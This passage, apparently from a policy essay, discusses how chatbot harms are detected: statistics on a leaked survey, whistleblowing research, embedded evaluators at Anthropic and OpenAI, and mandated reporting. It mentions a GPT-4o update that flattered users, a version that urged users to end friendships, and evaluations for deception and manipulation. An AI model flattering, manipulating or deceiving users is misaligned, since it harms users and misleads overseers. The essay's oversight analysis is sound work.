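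Finally, a statistician would repeat the analysis, because "twice as likely" could describe strong or weak evidence. Suppose 1,000 people in each group answered the survey, and 10 users of the old version and 20 of the new one regretted ending a friendship. If the versions were equally harmful, chance would still make the new one look at least this much worse about 4% of the time. If 5,000 people in each group had answered and the numbers were 50 and 100, chance would produce a gap at least that large less than once in 10,000 times.

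The statistician would also check whether the two groups replied to the survey at similar rates. If the new version had led its unhappiest users to ignore the survey, the result would understate the harm. Testers could then give both versions the same stories about friends who had quarrelled. If the new version recommended ending the friendship more often, that would help explain the survey result and make it harder to dismiss.

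### The objection that leaks are selective

A company could object that the analyst had picked its worst result. If the company had run 20 of the smaller surveys on harmless versions, there would be about an even chance that at least one looked as bad as hers. An authority should therefore ask for the results of all 20. With 5,000 replies in each group, that chance would be below 0.2% even across 20 surveys, so selection could not plausibly explain the result.

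Selected messages are harder to judge because nobody can calculate how often staff complain about versions that turn out to be harmless. An authority would need to see the rest of the discussion, including any replies that answered the complaint.

A leak may leave out relevant evidence, so it should not be treated as proof, but that is a poor reason to ignore it. The company holds the missing evidence and can produce it, as Facebook did when it published two of the leaked presentations about Instagram. But Facebook chose which documents to publish. Unlike a newspaper, an authority with subpoena power can demand the others.

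### Who uncovers corporate fraud

Research on corporate fraud gives some idea of how often employees expose wrongdoing. Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2009), in *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?*, examined 216 cases of alleged fraud between 1996 and 2004 at American companies with more than $750 million in assets. They read about 800 news articles per case to identify who exposed the alleged fraud.

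| Who exposed the alleged fraud | Share of cases |
|---|---|
| Employees | 17% |
| Regulators of the company's industry | 13% |
| News media | 13% |
| Auditors | 10% |
| Securities and Exchange Commission | 7% |
| Shareholders | 3% |
| Law firms | 3% |

Employees exposed more cases than auditors or the SEC, but someone other than an employee first revealed most cases. Employees' true share may be higher, because the researchers could not rule out secret tips from employees to journalists. The researchers credited the Enron case to the Texas edition of the Wall Street Journal rather than to Sherron Watkins, the employee the press called the whistleblower. When they weighted cases by the size of fines and settlements, the media's share rose to 24%.

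Money made a large difference to whether employees exposed fraud. Under a federal law, people who report fraud against the government can receive 15% to 30% of what it recovers. In healthcare, where the government pays many of the bills, employees exposed 41% of the cases, compared with 14% in other industries. By contrast, the researchers found no evidence that the protections for employees in the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 had any effect. Of the employees who gave their names, 82% said that the company had dismissed them, forced them out or significantly changed their duties.

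These figures may not apply well to chatbots. Fraud breaks a clear law and costs investors money, so short sellers, lawyers and journalists have reasons to look for it. Dyck and colleagues also drew their cases from shareholder lawsuits, so a harm that broke no clear law would probably not be in their sample. A chatbot that flatters users steals no government money, so an employee who reports it can't claim a reward from such money, and fewer professionals look for flattery. Employees might therefore expose a larger share of the cases that come to light, but far more cases might stay hidden.

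The share of fraud cases uncovered by auditors rose from 6% to 24% after a 2002 auditing standard gave them more responsibility for detecting fraud. The standard may not explain the whole increase, because the Enron and WorldCom scandals had also made people more alert. Still, the increase suggests that outsiders find more when looking is part of their job.

### Evaluators inside the company

Embedded evaluators are outside researchers who work within an AI company. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing only the finished model misses problems that arise earlier, and that many risks depend on a company's procedures as well as on the model. An outsider testing the finished GPT-4o update, for example, could not have learned that managers had overruled staff who had doubts about it. An embedded evaluator would be there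 even if no employee was willing to speak.

In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI promised evaluators "employee-like access". Anthropic has come closer to delivering it. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reported that six METR employees have company equipment, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's risk assessment teams. Anthropic can require narrow redactions, which METR may challenge publicly, but it cannot veto METR's findings on risks. But customer data is off limits, so METR could not follow what happened to users in conversations with Claude.

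OpenAI announced four assessors in November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. METR and Apollo will mainly study whether models act against their developers' intentions. Goodfire, a company that analyses the inner workings of models, will help OpenAI monitor training. The non-profit Transluce has the assignment closest to flattery. Its *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review, due to begin in early December, of OpenAI's internal tests for problems such as deception and manipulation. The review could find a gap like OpenAI's lack of a sycophancy test in April 2025.

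Transluce stated that its access is not comparable to "employee-like" access. OpenAI decides whether to grant its requests for more access, but Transluce can publish what it asked for and did not get. It cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, so if it had found the flattery in HH before the launch, it probably could not have warned the public. But it will give its full findings to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board.

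Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports a complaint by Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, that only two of the four assessors seemed able to talk to employees and none could read OpenAI's internal Slack. Staff had discussed the sycophancy of the GPT-4o update there. If an employee whom OpenAI has not approved in advance contacts Apollo, its evaluators must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation, so the analyst could not use them as a confidential channel. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, that no standards for such work exist yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships.

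The main weakness of embedded evaluators is that they need the company's consent. Anthropic and OpenAI choose their evaluators and set different terms for each. Anthropic also pays one of its evaluators, Accenture, with which it runs a joint business group. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) argued that a truly independent investigation would not give OpenAI the final say over much of what assessors examine. Mother Jones' parent organisation is suing OpenAI, but the assessors' published terms support the criticism.

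### Required publication of figures

Lawmakers could instead require developers to publish every few months how common emotional dependence, delusions and similar problems are among their users. Employees would not have to risk their jobs to reveal these figures, and developers could not stop publishing them when they became embarrassing. Regulators could also compare the published figures with what an employee told them.

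A company could lower its reported manipulation figures without improving its chatbot, by switching to a more accurate classifier. The law could require companies to publish their definitions and estimated error rates, and to report figures from both the old and new methods for at least one month whenever they switched. Readers would then see that the fall came from the new classifier.

A developer that searched carefully would look worse than one that barely searched. Independent auditors could reduce this bias by testing each company's classifier on the same set of conversations. But even accurate prevalence figures would not show whether the chatbot had caused the problem.

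### Data for outside researchers

Researchers with access to company data could study cause and effect. They could choose their own questions, publish unwelcome answers and check one another's work. The most useful data might be the results of A/B tests that companies have already run, because those tests assigned users at random. To protect privacy, researchers could send the company a program that analyses the data and receive only the totals.

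Researchers' access to chatbot data now depends largely on companies' goodwill, as it did for the three groups that Anthropic allowed to study Claude conversations. The EU's Digital Services Act gives approved researchers a right to request data from the largest online platforms and search engines, but this covers a chatbot only if it is part of such a service. A broader legal right would remove the need for consent, but a company would still know far more about its data than the researchers. For example, they could not request the analyst's friendship survey without knowing that it existed, but she could tell a regulator about it.
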